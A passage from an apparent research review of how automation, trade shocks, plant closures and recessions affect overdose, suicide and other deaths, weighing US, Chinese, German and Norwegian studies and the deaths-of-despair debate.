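- Automation raised overdose and suicide deaths more in states with less generous Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes.
- It raised suicide deaths less where unemployment insurance was more generous, and also where the minimum wage was higher.
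- It raised overdose deaths more in "right-to-work" states, where unions cannot require the workers they represent to pay fees.
- It raised overdose deaths more in areas with more prescription opioids per person.

These results are the most direct evidence that support for workers can reduce deaths from automation, but they come from comparing states that differ in many ways. States with generous Medicaid also tend to have higher minimum wages and stronger unions, so it is hard to tell which policy, or what other feature of those states, explains the results.

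The Medicaid finding deserves the most confidence because it appears in both the working paper and the later research, and because there is an obvious way it could work. Center for Retirement Research's *Automation of Jobs Fuels Overdose Deaths* notes that the more generous states spent some of the money on drug treatment. The opioid finding deserves the least confidence because its direction changed between drafts. In *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, overdose deaths rose more in states with lower prescribing. One version compares states and the other compares smaller areas, which might explain the reversal, but the result is still weak ground for policy. In the working paper, counties with more college graduates and more social capital (stronger community ties and local organizations) also had fewer overdose deaths for the same number of robots.

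### Imports from China and car plant closures

Robots are only one reason factory jobs disappeared. In October 2000 the US Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations. The US already charged low tariffs on Chinese goods, but the government had to renew them every year. Without renewal, tariffs would have jumped to rates dating from 1930. The new law removed that threat, and American firms became more willing to buy from China or move production there.

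*Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (Pierce and Schott, 2018) used the size of the threatened tariff jump to measure how much each industry had been protected. The jump averaged 30 percentage points and varied widely between industries. The paper calculated each county's exposure by averaging the jumps across its industries, weighting them by their shares of the county's 1990 jobs and counting services as zero. Most of the variation between industries comes from tariffs that Congress set 70 years earlier, so it is unlikely to reflect a county's health in 2000.

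Pierce and Schott compared a county a quarter of the way up the ranking of exposure to import competition with one three-quarters of the way up. After 2000, overdose deaths in the more exposed county rose by an extra 2 to 3 per 100,000 people a year, when the average rate was about 5. The increase appeared only among white people, and in most age groups between 20 and 54. Unemployment rose and labor force participation fell, each by 1 to 2 percentage points, and disability payments increased. Pierce and Schott suggest that some people may have first received opioids while applying for disability benefits. They also suggest that the trade law did more damage because it was abrupt, forcing many workers to change jobs in a short time. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not compare the law with a slower opening to trade.

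The sharpest local shocks are closures of whole plants. Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*, studied 112 heavily industrial counties near car assembly plants between 1999 and 2016. Plants closed near 29 of the counties and stayed open near the other 83. Owners usually gave little warning and shut the plant within a year or two of the announcement.

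Before the closures, opioid deaths in the two groups followed similar trends. Afterwards they rose faster near the closed plants in each of the next five years and then leveled off. By the fifth year there were 8.6 more opioid deaths per 100,000 adults under 66 than expected, an increase of about 85%, with a margin of error from 2.6 to 14.6. White men aged 18 to 34 had the largest rise, at 20 per 100,000, compared with 13 among older white men and 6 among young white women. Many of these men would have been too young to have built a career at the plant, which suggests that losing the prospect of a good job can be harmful too. However, some may have worked there, and the data can't separate them.

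The estimates for separate causes of death are less consistent than the headline results.

| Study | Shock | Drug deaths | Suicide | Heart disease and other illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Robots, 1993–2007 | Higher | Higher | Higher (cardiovascular) |
| Gihleb and colleagues | Robots, 2005–2011 | Higher (with alcohol deaths) | No clear effect | Not studied |
| Pierce and Schott | Chinese imports, 1990–2013 | Higher (white people only) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
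| Venkataramani and colleagues | Car plant closures, 1999–2016 | Higher (opioids) | Not studied | Not studied |

All four studies found more drug deaths, but only one found more suicides. The import study's results on suicide changed between versions. Pierce and Schott's 2016 version reported more suicides and fewer fatal heart attacks in exposed counties, their 2018 draft shows little effect on suicide, and the abstract of the published version, *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (2020), mentions only overdoses.

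The lack of a measured increase in suicides is consistent with the closure studies. Browning and Heinesen estimated 5 extra suicides per 10,000 displaced Danish men over four years. If 2% of a county's residents lost their jobs and the same rate applied to them, the county would have one extra suicide per 100,000 residents over those four years. Pierce and Schott put the average American rate at 10 per 100,000 a year, so a county comparison could easily miss the increase.

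### Fewer injuries at work

Robots also take over tasks that injure people. Gihleb and colleagues used injury records that US workplaces reported to the federal safety regulator between 2005 and 2011. When robot exposure was higher by 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers (one standard deviation, a typical gap between places), there were about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. That was a drop of 16% relative to the average, and the drop in manufacturing was 28%. These are rates per worker, so they did not fall just because there were fewer workers. But they found no clear fall in the rate of the most serious injuries, those that kept people off work.

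ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, summarizes an Italian study of 15 manufacturing industries in 18 countries. Between 2011 and 2019, a 10% increase in robots per worker was associated with about 2% fewer injuries but only 0.07% fewer deaths at work. Gunadi and Ryu (2021), in *Does the rise of robotic technology make people healthier?*, applied the exposure method to US cities and found that a 10% increase in robots was associated with a fall of about 10% in the share of low-skilled people reporting poor health. They think this is partly because these people moved to less physical work.

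Both kinds of result can be true in the same town. Gihleb and colleagues found that the same 1.34-robot difference that reduced injuries also raised drug and alcohol deaths by 10.5% and the number of days people reported poor mental health by 14.9%. Exposure rose by only 0.37 robots over those six years, which would scale the increases down to about 3% and 4%. A survey of general health mostly reflects the many residents who kept their jobs or found easier ones, and a few extra deaths per 100,000 are too rare to show up in it.

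For each additional robot per 1,000 workers, Gihleb and colleagues' estimate implies roughly 900 fewer injuries a year per 100,000 full-time workers, while O'Brien and colleagues' implies 8 more deaths per 100,000 middle-aged men and 4 more per 100,000 women. These figures are hard to weigh against each other because they cover different people and different years, and most of the injuries avoided were not severe.

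The harm to mental health does not appear everywhere. In Germany, Gihleb and colleagues found fewer disabilities among workers in robot-heavy industries and no clear change in their mental health. Giuntella credits the country's strong job protection, according to Insurance Journal's *Robots May Reduce Physical Injuries But Raise Substance Abuse, Mental Health Issues* (2022).

### Why two Chinese studies disagree

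China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and researchers there have reached opposite conclusions about workers' mental health. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformation to Industrial Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Mental Health*, found that workers in cities with more robots had better mental health. (Despite the title, their measure of AI is industrial robots.) Yuan and Wang (2026), in *Industrial robots and worker health in China*, found that robots made the mental health of manufacturing workers worse. Both used the same national household survey and a version of the same exposure formula. They differ in most other respects:

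| | Yang and colleagues | Yuan and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Survey years | 2014 | 2010–2022 |
| Sample | 7,731 employed people in all sectors | 9,080 responses from manufacturing workers and 15,976 from others, analyzed separately |
| Comparison | Cities with many robots against cities with few | Each city against itself as robots spread, allowing for trends in its province |
| Questions | Six on distress in the past month, analyzed one by one | Several on mood in the past week, including happiness, averaged |
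| Effect of one standard deviation more robots | 0.02 to 0.06 points better on a 5-point scale | 0.005 points worse for manufacturing workers and 0.005 better for others, on a 4-point scale |

The most important difference between the studies is the type of comparison. China's robots are concentrated in its rich coastal manufacturing regions, where people may feel better for many other reasons. Yang and colleagues adjusted for each city's income, wages and unemployment, but one year of data can't remove every lasting difference between, say, Shenzhen and a poor inland city. They also predicted Chinese robot numbers from American ones, but this doesn't solve the problem because the prediction still depends on each city's mix of industries. Yuan and Wang followed cities over time, which removes lasting differences between them.

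Combining the sectors may also have hidden a problem among factory workers. Averaging the two groups in Yuan and Wang's study by size gives a very slightly positive overall effect on mental health, as in the earlier study. Timing could also matter, because large-scale use of robots in China had only begun around 2013, during a labor shortage, and Yang and colleagues found that workers in robot-heavy cities earned more and worked shorter hours. By 2022 the balance of benefits and harms may have shifted.

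Yuan and Wang have the better design, but the effect they found on mental health is too small to matter much in practice. They found a larger effect on general health. One standard deviation more robots reduced the share of manufacturing workers who said their health had held steady or improved over the past year by 2.1 percentage points. They report that the harm was clear only among production workers with rural household registration (*hukou*), which limits access to public services in cities, and that medical insurance reduced the harm. The estimates for urban workers are too imprecise to show that they fared better.

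Neither study measures the harm of losing a job to automation, because people who had lost a job and not found another are largely missing from both. Yang and colleagues kept only employed people, and Yuan and Wang grouped workers by the industry and occupation they work in. Robots may not bring physical benefits everywhere, since Yang and colleagues cite research that found more frequent and more serious injuries in emerging economies where workers' skills did not match the machines.

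### Objections to the exposure method

Old manufacturing towns had been losing jobs and young people for decades, so death rates in exposed places might have risen even without robots. Researchers usually check for this by comparing more and less exposed places before the shock. Pierce and Schott found that overdose deaths in more and less exposed counties moved together throughout the 1990s and diverged only after 2000. Gihleb and colleagues found that robot exposure after 2005 did not predict changes in injury rates between 1996 and 2001. Yuan and Wang have no health data from before robots spread, so they checked that their predicted exposure was unrelated to each city's income, pollution and medical services in 2005. O'Brien and colleagues adjusted for each place's earlier population, economy and industries.

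In the United States, the obvious alternative explanation is that opioids hit the same places at the same time. Some economists, including Christopher Ruhm, attribute most of the variation in overdose deaths to the supply of drugs rather than to economic conditions. Pierce and Schott's results barely changed when they adjusted for state opioid laws. When they compared only counties within the same state and year, which removes any statewide change in drug supply, they still found an increase, but the estimate was much less precise. *The Contributions of Socioeconomic and Opioid Supply Factors to Geographic Variation*, a study of drug deaths among white Americans, found that economic distress was a key predictor in rural areas and opioid exposure was a key predictor in cities.

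The most likely explanation is that job loss and the drug supply both matter and make each other worse, since losing a job is more dangerous where addictive drugs are easy to get. If so, the number of overdose deaths in these studies would be a poor guide to other countries, or to future job losses in places with a different drug supply. This also matters to the national debate over deaths of despair, which Anne Case and Angus Deaton trace to the long decline in opportunities for less-educated workers.

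The estimates also depend on few industries. Robots are so concentrated in car making and electronics that a study of robot exposure can end up comparing car towns with everywhere else. Yuan and Wang recalculated exposure without those two industries and got similar results. Venkataramani and colleagues couldn't run a similar check because the closures they studied were all in car making and happened in only ten commuting zones. But they found that closures had a much smaller and statistically unclear effect in nearby counties with little manufacturing, as one would expect if lost factory work was the cause.

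Using robot adoption abroad removes the influence of local conditions, but not of events that affect an industry worldwide. For example, tougher competition might have led car makers in both Europe and America to cut jobs and buy robots, and the method would then attribute all the job losses to the robots. The robot data are also rough. About a third of robots are not classified by industry, and US figures by industry start only in 2004, so studies of the 1990s have to rely on European patterns.

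Migration could also distort the results. If healthy people leave a struggling county, its death rate rises even if nobody's health gets worse. Venkataramani and colleagues found no sign that closures changed migration, but the risk is greater for slower declines lasting a decade or more.

Comparing counties cannot detect effects that were the same in every county. For this reason, Pierce and Schott note that they cannot say how much of the national rise in deaths was due to trade. The estimate that robots explain 12% of the rise in overdose deaths assumes that counties without new robots were unaffected. That assumption is fairly safe for robots, which are concentrated in a few industries. But AI could reach office jobs in almost every county at about the same time, so the same method could miss much of the harm.

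## Deaths of despair and recessions in national death rates

National death rates include nationwide effects that county comparisons miss. The Princeton economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who coined the term "deaths of despair", used them to make the best-known argument that the loss of good jobs has shortened American lives.

### The rise in midlife deaths

Case and Deaton (2015), in *Rising morbidity and mortality in midlife among white non-Hispanic Americans*, compared death rates at ages 45 to 54 in the United States and six other rich countries. From 1978 to 1998 the rate for white Americans fell by about 2% a year, in line with the other countries. After 1998 the other countries kept up that pace, while the rate for white non-Hispanic Americans rose by about 0.5% a year until 2013. Rates for Black and Hispanic Americans kept falling, although Black Americans still had the highest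 rate in 2013, at 582 per 100,000 compared with 415 for white Americans. Case and Deaton calculate that if the white rate had kept falling at its earlier pace, 488,500 fewer people would have died between 1999 and 2013.

The table shows how death rates among white non-Hispanic Americans aged 45 to 54 changed between 1999 and 2013, in deaths per 100,000 a year.

| Education | All causes | Drug and alcohol poisoning | Suicide | Chronic liver disease | All-cause rate in 2013 |
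|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +34 | +22 | +10 | +5 | 415 |
| High school or less | +134 | +44 | +17 | +12 | 736 |
| Some college | −3 | +15 | +6 | +3 | 288 |
| Bachelor's degree or more | −57 | +5 | +3 | −1 | 178 |

Across the whole group, deaths from poisoning, suicide and liver disease rose by 37 per 100,000, more than the total rise of 34, so the death rate from all other causes fell slightly. But among people with no education beyond high school, the worst-affected group, these "deaths of despair" account for only about 55% of the increase. This group's death rate rose from 2.6 times that of graduates in 1999 to 4.1 times in 2013.

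Survivors' health also worsened. The share of white Americans in this age group who said in government surveys that they were unable to work doubled to 9%. More of them reported chronic pain, and the share with symptoms of serious mental illness rose from 3.9% to 4.8%.

### From lost jobs to despair

In 2015 Case and Deaton suggested economic insecurity only as a possible cause. They developed the idea in *Mortality and morbidity in the 21st century* (2017) and in their 2020 book, *Deaths of Despair and the Future of Capitalism*.

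Their argument starts with factory jobs that once let a man without a degree support a family. From about 1970 those jobs became scarcer and wages for people without degrees stagnated. Unions shrank, and their members lost bargaining power and often a social life. Men with poor prospects were less likely to marry, more children grew up in homes their fathers had left, and fewer people went to church. Each generation without degrees entered adulthood with less of this support than the one before. The disadvantages accumulated as its members aged, and some turned to drink, drugs or suicide.

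Case and Deaton agree that opioids mattered. They argue that the long decline put people at risk, and that drug companies, and later dealers, then made that risk far deadlier by selling them opioids.

Sullivan and von Wachter counted deaths among men who lost particular jobs, whereas Case and Deaton describe a decline in what a whole class of people could expect from life, which could harm even someone who never lost a job. Case and Deaton therefore don't expect deaths to follow the business cycle, and they point out that deaths of despair did not surge in the Great Recession of 2007–2009.

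### Death rates up to 2026

Overdose deaths rose much further after 2013 but have recently dropped sharply. The CDC's *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (2026) puts the national rate at 14.7 per 100,000 in 2014, 32.6 in 2022 and 23.1 in 2024. Its provisional figures for 2025, in *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), show a further fall of almost 14%. Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, estimates about 67,000 deaths in the year to April 2026, 40% below the peak in 2023. The rate is still about three times what it was in 1999. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, found that deaths still rose in 430 of the 1,624 counties where he could measure a change.

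Alcohol deaths have come down less. Among people aged 45 and over, the rate rose from 19.5 per 100,000 in 2014 to 30.2 in 2021 and was still 25.2 in 2024, according to the CDC's *Number of Deaths and Age-Adjusted Alcohol-Induced Death Rates in Adults*.

The suicide rate has changed little since 2015, staying between 13.3 and 14.2 per 100,000. Trust for America's Health's *Pain in the Nation 2026* (2026) puts it at 13.7 in 2024. The CDC's *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group* reports that between 2018 and 2023 the rate rose 6.9% among people aged 45 to 64 and fell among those under 25.

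Meanwhile, the country as a whole has recovered. Life expectancy reached a record 79 years in 2024, and *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports that the age-adjusted death rate in 2025 was the lowest ever recorded, at 689.2 per 100,000.

The education gap kept widening until at least 2021. In a 2023 paper, Case and Deaton estimated that 25-year-old Americans with a bachelor's degree could expect to outlive those without one by 2.6 years in 1992, 6.3 years in 2019 and 8.5 years in 2021. COVID-19 caused much of the increase after 2019. The problem is also no longer confined to white Americans. *The U-Shaped Curve of Health Inequalities Over the 20th and 21st Centuries* cites evidence that death rates have risen since 2010 among Black and Hispanic people without degrees. The gap has probably narrowed since 2021, because overdose and COVID-19 deaths have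 both fallen, but the CDC's provisional tables for 2025 don't break deaths down by education.

### Drug supply as the main cause

In his review essay *Living and Dying in America*, the economist Christopher Ruhm calls Case and Deaton's book "a fascinating account" but thinks they have the main cause wrong. He argues that more Americans died because dangerous drugs became cheaper and easier to get.

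Ruhm (2018), in *Deaths of Despair or Drug Problems?*, compared counties whose economies weakened between 1999 and 2015 with counties that did better. Drug deaths rose faster in the weakening counties, but most of that difference disappeared once he adjusted for other ways the counties differed. He estimates that economic change explains less than a tenth of the national rise in drug deaths. The groups at greatest risk also changed as the available drugs changed, which economic decline does not easily explain.

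Case and Deaton reply in *Deaths of despair redux* (2018) that Ruhm rejected a theory they do not hold. They had already tested whether economic conditions over a decade or so explain the deaths and concluded that those conditions do not. They use "despair" to mean the effect of a much longer decline.

They are right about this, and it weakens Ruhm's test. A town that lost its mills in 1985 might show no economic change between 1999 and 2015 and still have many people at risk when opioids arrived. But the reply makes their theory hard to test. If damage can take forty years to appear, and can reach people who never lost a job, almost any pattern of deaths would fit the theory.

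Ruhm's estimate is close to the 12% that Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien attributed to robots. It covers different years and a broader set of economic changes, but on either estimate, other causes account for about nine-tenths of the rise. A car plant closure can nearly double opioid deaths nearby and still add little to the national total, because few Americans live near one.

The recent data mostly support Ruhm. Between 1999 and 2013, suicides and poisonings rose together in all four regions of the country, as one would expect if despair caused both. But the overdose rate more than doubled between 2014 and 2022 and then fell by 40% from its peak, while the suicide rate stayed within a range of about one death per 100,000 people. The rate of factory job loss did not double after 2014, and the jobs did not return after 2023. Changes in the drug supply, mainly the spread of fentanyl, fit the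 timing much better.

Besides supply, Dasgupta considers changes in how people use drugs, and public health measures such as wider access to naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. He cites an estimate that the pandemic and its restrictions could account for up to 49% of the increase in 2020, and he warns against attributing the 2023 turn to a single cause. The CDC has not worked out how much each factor contributed. All of these factors explain when people died better than why so many were using dangerous drugs in the first place, which is the question Case and Deaton set out to answer.

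### Does measured despair predict the deaths?

For years neither side had measured despair. *Unpacking Psychological Vulnerabilities in Deaths of Despair* notes that the early work inferred it from how people died. The paper's survey evidence offers Case and Deaton some support. Between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s, Americans of low socioeconomic status reported much more negative emotion and much less satisfaction with life.

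Ruhm (2024), in *"Despair" and Death in the United States*, tested whether worsening mental health predicted deaths. He found that it contributed to deaths but was not the main explanation for their rise. The deaths it predicted also differed from the drug, alcohol and suicide deaths that Case and Deaton had named. Ruhm would keep drug deaths and possibly alcohol deaths on the list, but replace suicide with heart disease, lower respiratory disease, homicide and conceivably cancer.

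Oddly, this measure of poor mental health predicts heart disease better than it predicts suicide. Perhaps the surveys pick up ordinary stress and low mood, which are common, and miss the severe illness that precedes many suicides. Still, the revised list overlaps with the causes O'Brien and colleagues linked to robots, which is another reason to count deaths from all causes.

### Other rich countries

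Germany, France, Britain and Sweden also lost factory jobs, and robots spread faster in much of Europe than in the United States. These countries did not have a similar epidemic of deaths of despair, which suggests that job loss alone is not enough to cause one. Case and Deaton raised this problem themselves in 2015, noting that median earnings in some rich countries had grown even more slowly than in the United States without the same rise in deaths.

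They have offered several replies. In 2015 they suggested that American workers faced more risk in retirement because their pensions increasingly depended on the stock market. In the 2020 book they mainly blamed American health care. Employers pay for much of it, which makes low-paid workers expensive to hire and holds down their wages. They also point to a thinner safety net, and to regulators who let companies sell opioids far more freely than European governments did.

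These replies are plausible and fit evidence from within the United States, where robots raised overdose deaths less in states with generous Medicaid programs. But they narrow the original claim. If safety nets and drug regulation determine whether job losses lead to deaths, American deaths could fall even if no factory jobs come back.

Free health care evidently doesn't prevent deaths of despair by itself. Britain has it, yet *An ecological study of temporal trends in 'deaths of despair'*, which covers England and Wales, describes UK drug deaths as still rising, unlike those in many European countries, and suicides as rising since 2016. Life expectancy dipped across much of the rich world in 2014–15, and most countries soon recovered, but Britain and the United States did not, according to *They're not mentally ill, their lives are just shit*, a study of a former industrial area in North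 East England. *US exceptionalism?* (Dowd, Doniec and colleagues, 2024) compares deaths at ages 25 to 64 across rich countries and Central and Eastern Europe. It finds that British rates remain far below American ones but show signs of worsening relative to other rich countries. Britain lost much of its heavy industry in the 1980s, some thirty years before the rise in deaths. That delay fits Case and Deaton's idea of slow damage, but the same rise would be expected if drugs became more available in the 2010s.

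### Recessions and total deaths

Fewer people usually die in recessions, which is surprising if losing a job raises the risk of death. In an influential 2000 study, Ruhm compared US states over the 1970s and 1980s and found that when a state's unemployment rate rose, its death rate fell. Later researchers found the same in Canada and several European countries. Suicides, however, rose with unemployment.

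The most careful recent study, *Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025), uses the fact that the Great Recession hit some parts of the United States much harder than others. It compares the rise in unemployment between 2007 and 2009 in each of 741 commuting zones with changes in the local age-adjusted death rate until 2016. For every percentage point that unemployment rose, the death rate fell by 0.5%. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points in the average zone, so a shock of that size lowered the annual death rate by about 2.3%. The effect lasted at least ten years, though the later estimates are much less certain. An effect of this size would give one in 25 people aged 55 an extra year of life.

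Most experts did not expect this. When Finkelstein and colleagues surveyed more than 300 experts in 2023, half predicted that the recession had raised mortality and only 27% predicted that it had lowered it.

Several details help explain the result:

- About three-quarters of the avoided deaths were among people aged 65 and over, few of whom had jobs to lose.
- Nearly half were from heart and circulatory disease. Car accidents made up about 7%.
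- Cancer deaths did not change. That is reassuring, because if healthy people had simply moved or the population counts were wrong, cancer rates should have shifted too.
- The whole decline was among people with a high school education or less, the same group whose death rate rose most in Case and Deaton's data.

Finkelstein and colleagues conclude that most of the fall in deaths came from reduced economic activity around people, and little of it from changes in how the unemployed lived. They found no clear improvement in smoking, drinking or exercise, and deaths fell immediately, whereas healthier habits take years to lower death rates. Air pollution is the best-supported explanation. Levels of fine particles, which damage the heart and lungs, fell more in places the recession hit harder, and stayed lower. Cleaner air could explain at least a fifth of the fall in deaths, and possibly all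 of it.

The range is wide because it depends on how deadly one assumes fine particles to be. The size of the total effect is also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers assigned older people to where they had lived in 2003, so that later moves could not distort the result, the fall in their death rate for each percentage-point rise in unemployment shrank from 0.51% to 0.37%, which is still a clear decline.

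Finkelstein and colleagues found that suicides fell slightly at first, whereas the earlier research found that they rose. Over 2010–2016, suicides were 1.7% lower for each additional point of unemployment, and deaths of despair as a group were 1.4% lower. They suggest that cleaner air may have played a part, but this is speculative. The older studies compare suicide with unemployment in the same year, so they may capture the immediate distress, while this study follows the harder-hit places for a decade. The closure studies agree with the older work on the short run and are the better evidence on what happens to displaced workers.

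A bigger limitation is that the study, like those of robots, cannot detect nationwide effects, such as those of the stock market crash or a general rise in anxiety. Deaths across the country fell more slowly after 2006 than before, and the method cannot show whether the recession was responsible. The effect on deaths may also depend on how severe a recession is. Finkelstein and colleagues found that the effects of local shocks were proportional to their severity, but they cite a study of almost three dozen countries over 200 years in which small recessions reduced deaths and large ones increased them.

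### How displaced workers can die more often while total deaths fall

The recession research does not contradict the closure studies. Displaced workers are a small, fairly young group, and most deaths happen among the old.

In a hypothetical country of one million people, 8,000 die in a normal year. A recession displaces 20,000 workers, which would add about four percentage points to the unemployment rate if half the population is in the labor force. These workers are mostly middle-aged, so only 80 would normally die in a year. In this example, displacement doubles their risk of death, while cleaner air and safer roads cut everyone else's by 3%.

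| | Deaths in a normal year | Deaths in the recession |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 displaced workers | 80 | 160 |
| Everyone else | 7,920 | 7,682 |
| Total | 8,000 | 7,842 |

Total deaths fall by 2%, although displaced workers are twice as likely to die. Their risk of death would have to rise about fourfold before the national death rate went up. The national rate can therefore fall even when people who lost their jobs are severely harmed.

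### National trends and automation

National figures are even less suited to detecting harm from AI. Suppose AI displaced a million American workers and they fared as Browning and Heinesen's Danish men did. About 500 more of them would die by suicide over four years, or 125 a year. That would add about a quarter of one percent to the country's nearly 49,000 annual suicides, while the suicide rate moved by 3% between 2023 and 2024 alone. Deaths from all causes would rise by roughly 900 a year, out of 3.1 million. Neither the record-low death rate of 2025 nor a future rise in suicide or overdose would therefore be evidence of whether AI job losses are deadly.

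Job losses from AI may not come with the health benefits of a recession. In a recession, people lose work because the economy produces less, so there is less traffic and air pollution. A firm that automates cuts workers while producing as much or more. If cleaner air is the main reason deaths fall in recessions, automation could harm displaced workers without the offsetting benefit to everyone else. No one has tested this directly, but it is a good reason not to cite the recession findings as reassurance about AI.

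Case and Deaton's work supports a more general warning that the death rate of a large group can rise for fifteen years while the economy grows and the national average improves. Researchers took most of that time to notice. The work offers much less evidence about whether the speed of job loss matters. The decline they describe took decades, so if they are right, a slow loss of good jobs can also do great damage, and slowing automation would not be enough unless something replaced what the jobs had provided.

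The people at risk may also be different this time. In Case and Deaton's data, mortality fell among college graduates, but AI now threatens many of the jobs that degrees led to. A degree might continue to protect people through better health habits, savings and social ties, or it might have protected them mainly by getting them a good job. Past trends cannot show which is right, because graduates as a group have not yet lost their good jobs. The evidence of risk is more direct for young people, as Finkelstein and colleagues cite research by Hannes Schwandt and Till von Wachter, who found that Americans who entered the labor market during a recession had higher death rates decades later.

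## Fear of replacement among people still in work

Most college graduates still have good jobs, but many can now imagine losing them to AI, and that fear may affect their health well before any layoff. Fear also affects far more people than job loss does. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees announces that software will replace 100 of them, and takes six months to decide which. All 1,000 spend those months wondering whether to look for other work or put off buying a house. If the wait did each of them a tenth as much harm as a layoff, it would do as much harm in total as the layoffs.

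Automation can also make a job worse for the people who keep it, by speeding up the work or leaving them only the repetitive parts. Someone can suffer from this without fearing a layoff. The two problems have different remedies, so it matters which one a study has detected.

### Following the same workers over time

Anxious people are more likely to say they fear losing their jobs, so the better studies use panel surveys, which question the same people every year or two. In an invented example, two workers fill in a mental health questionnaire on which 50 is average and higher is better. Anna, who works in a car plant, scores 44, and Ben, who makes furniture, scores 52. Four years later the car plant has many more robots and the furniture workshop still has none. Anna's score has fallen 3 points to 41 and Ben's 1 point to 51, so the estimated effect of the robots is a loss of 2 points. The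 original 8-point gap, which may reflect temperament, family or health, does not affect the estimate. Economists call this method individual fixed effects.

It removes only what stays constant in a person's life. If car sales slumped in the same four years, that would also have lowered Anna's score. Like the Chinese robot studies, most of this research leaves out anyone the robots displaced.

### Robots and German factory workers

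In *Are they coming for us?* (2024), Ana Lucia Abeliansky, Matthias Beulmann and Klaus Prettner matched 2002–2018 data on workers' mental health from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, with the stock of robots in 14 manufacturing industries. Workers' mental health worsened as robots became more common in their industry.

The estimated effect of robots on mental health was small. In an earlier version of their study, covering 2002 to 2014, Abeliansky and Beulmann (2019) estimated that a 10% rise in robots per worker lowered mental health by 0.59% of a standard deviation. At that rate, doubling the number of robots per worker would lower it by about 4% of a standard deviation. They calculated a much larger fall, 118% of a standard deviation, for rubber and plastics, where robots per worker rose by about 2,000%. But they multiplied 0.59 by 200, which ignores that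 increases of 10% compound. It takes about 32 of them to produce a 21-fold rise, so if each increase did the same harm, the fall would be about 19% of a standard deviation.

The researchers used mediation analysis to find out why. They estimated the link between robots and mental health, then added workers' worries about job security to the model and measured how much of the link disappeared. Those worries accounted for much of it, as did a weaker sense of achievement at work. The second finding surprised the researchers, since robots might have freed people from dull tasks. WU Vienna's *Humans vs. machines?* (2024) reports their explanation, which is that workers probably feel less connected to the finished product.

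Mediation analysis has a weakness here because the same person reports both the worry and the low mood, often in the same interview, and low mood makes people more worried about everything, including their job. The results fit the idea that fear of job loss harms mental health, but low mood probably also causes some of the fear.

In *The hidden costs of technological change* (2025), researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research used the same panel, for 2014 to 2022, to compare workers by how easily machines could do their occupation's tasks, rather than by how many robots had been installed. Job insecurity and worries about future finances accounted for most of the link between automation risk and poor health, and mattered more than factors specific to automation. If so, workers may fear financial trouble more than automation itself, and income support might ease that fear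 as well as the hardship.

Gihleb and colleagues also followed German workers and found no clear change in their mental health as robots spread. An effect as small as Abeliansky and Beulmann's would be easy to miss, so the two findings may not conflict. Abeliansky and Beulmann's findings about who suffers most are weaker still. The 2019 version of their paper found harm mainly among younger workers and mid-level occupations, while the published version found the most harm among workers close to retirement and those in low-skilled and routine jobs. With only 14 to 21 industries to compare, changing the years or industry groupings can evidently alter such results substantially.

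### Robots and sick leave in Norway

*Sick of Robots* (Umblijs and Østbakken, 2025) uses Norwegian records rather than questionnaires. It identifies manufacturers buying their first industrial robot from import records for 2003 to 2018, then tracks their employees' doctor-certified sick leave from three years before the purchase to four years after. It compares these workers with employees of firms that bought their first robot at least five years later, so both groups worked for firms that chose to automate.

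Sick leave rose by 1.7 days a year per worker, or about 14%. The table shows the change by type of worker, with asterisks marking differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Workers | All sick leave | Muscle and joint problems | Psychological problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | +0.4* | +0.2* | +0.3* |
| Engineers and technicians | +1.2 | +0.4* | +0.1* |
| Blue-collar workers | +2.7 | +1.5 | +0.2* |
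| Blue-collar workers with routine tasks | +4.8 | +2.4 | +0.4* |

Office workers fared best. Injuries also rose among engineers and technicians, probably because maintenance engineers work inside the robots' safety cages. Employees of firms that bought their first robot after 2008 took 1.3 extra days off, compared with 2.7 at firms that automated earlier. Umblijs and Østbakken suggest that newer robots may be safer.

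About half of the total increase came from muscle and joint problems, which suggests repetitive strain more than fear. Sick leave for psychological problems rose by 0.18 days from a base of about 1.2, or roughly 15%, about the same proportion as sick leave overall. That estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but it is also compatible with a rise of 30%, so the study does not rule out psychological harm.

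Sick leave is also a poor measure of fear. Someone afraid of losing a job may avoid calling in sick, and Umblijs and Østbakken cite several studies that found less sick leave in less secure jobs. Norwegians probably have less to fear, since the law guarantees full sick pay for up to a year and protects workers well against unfair dismissal. In China, where many workers have less protection, Yuan and Wang found slightly worse mental health among manufacturing workers as robots spread. Yang and colleagues found the opposite, but their study had a weaker design.

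### AI exposure and wellbeing

The longest study of AI and workers' wellbeing also comes from the German panel. Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella used a 2020 survey question about how often people worked with systems that process language, images or information. They classed an occupation as exposed if an above-average share of its workers used such systems at least weekly. They compared people in exposed and unexposed occupations before and after 2015, when more German firms began adopting AI. To exclude occupational choices influenced by AI, they kept only people who had started work before 2000 and classified them by the first occupation the survey recorded.

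In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being*, Giuntella, König and Stella (2023) found that workers exposed to AI had become less satisfied with their lives and jobs since 2015 and more worried about job security and money. Their life satisfaction fell by about 0.04 standard deviations, which the researchers put at 13% of the effect of being unemployed. The study found no clear effect on mental health, anxiety or depression.

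The effect is small for each person but large in total. If the 13% estimate is right, an exposed worker loses about an eighth as much life satisfaction as an unemployed person. The study classed 62% of its sample as exposed, so their combined loss would match that from an extra 8 people in every 100 being out of work.

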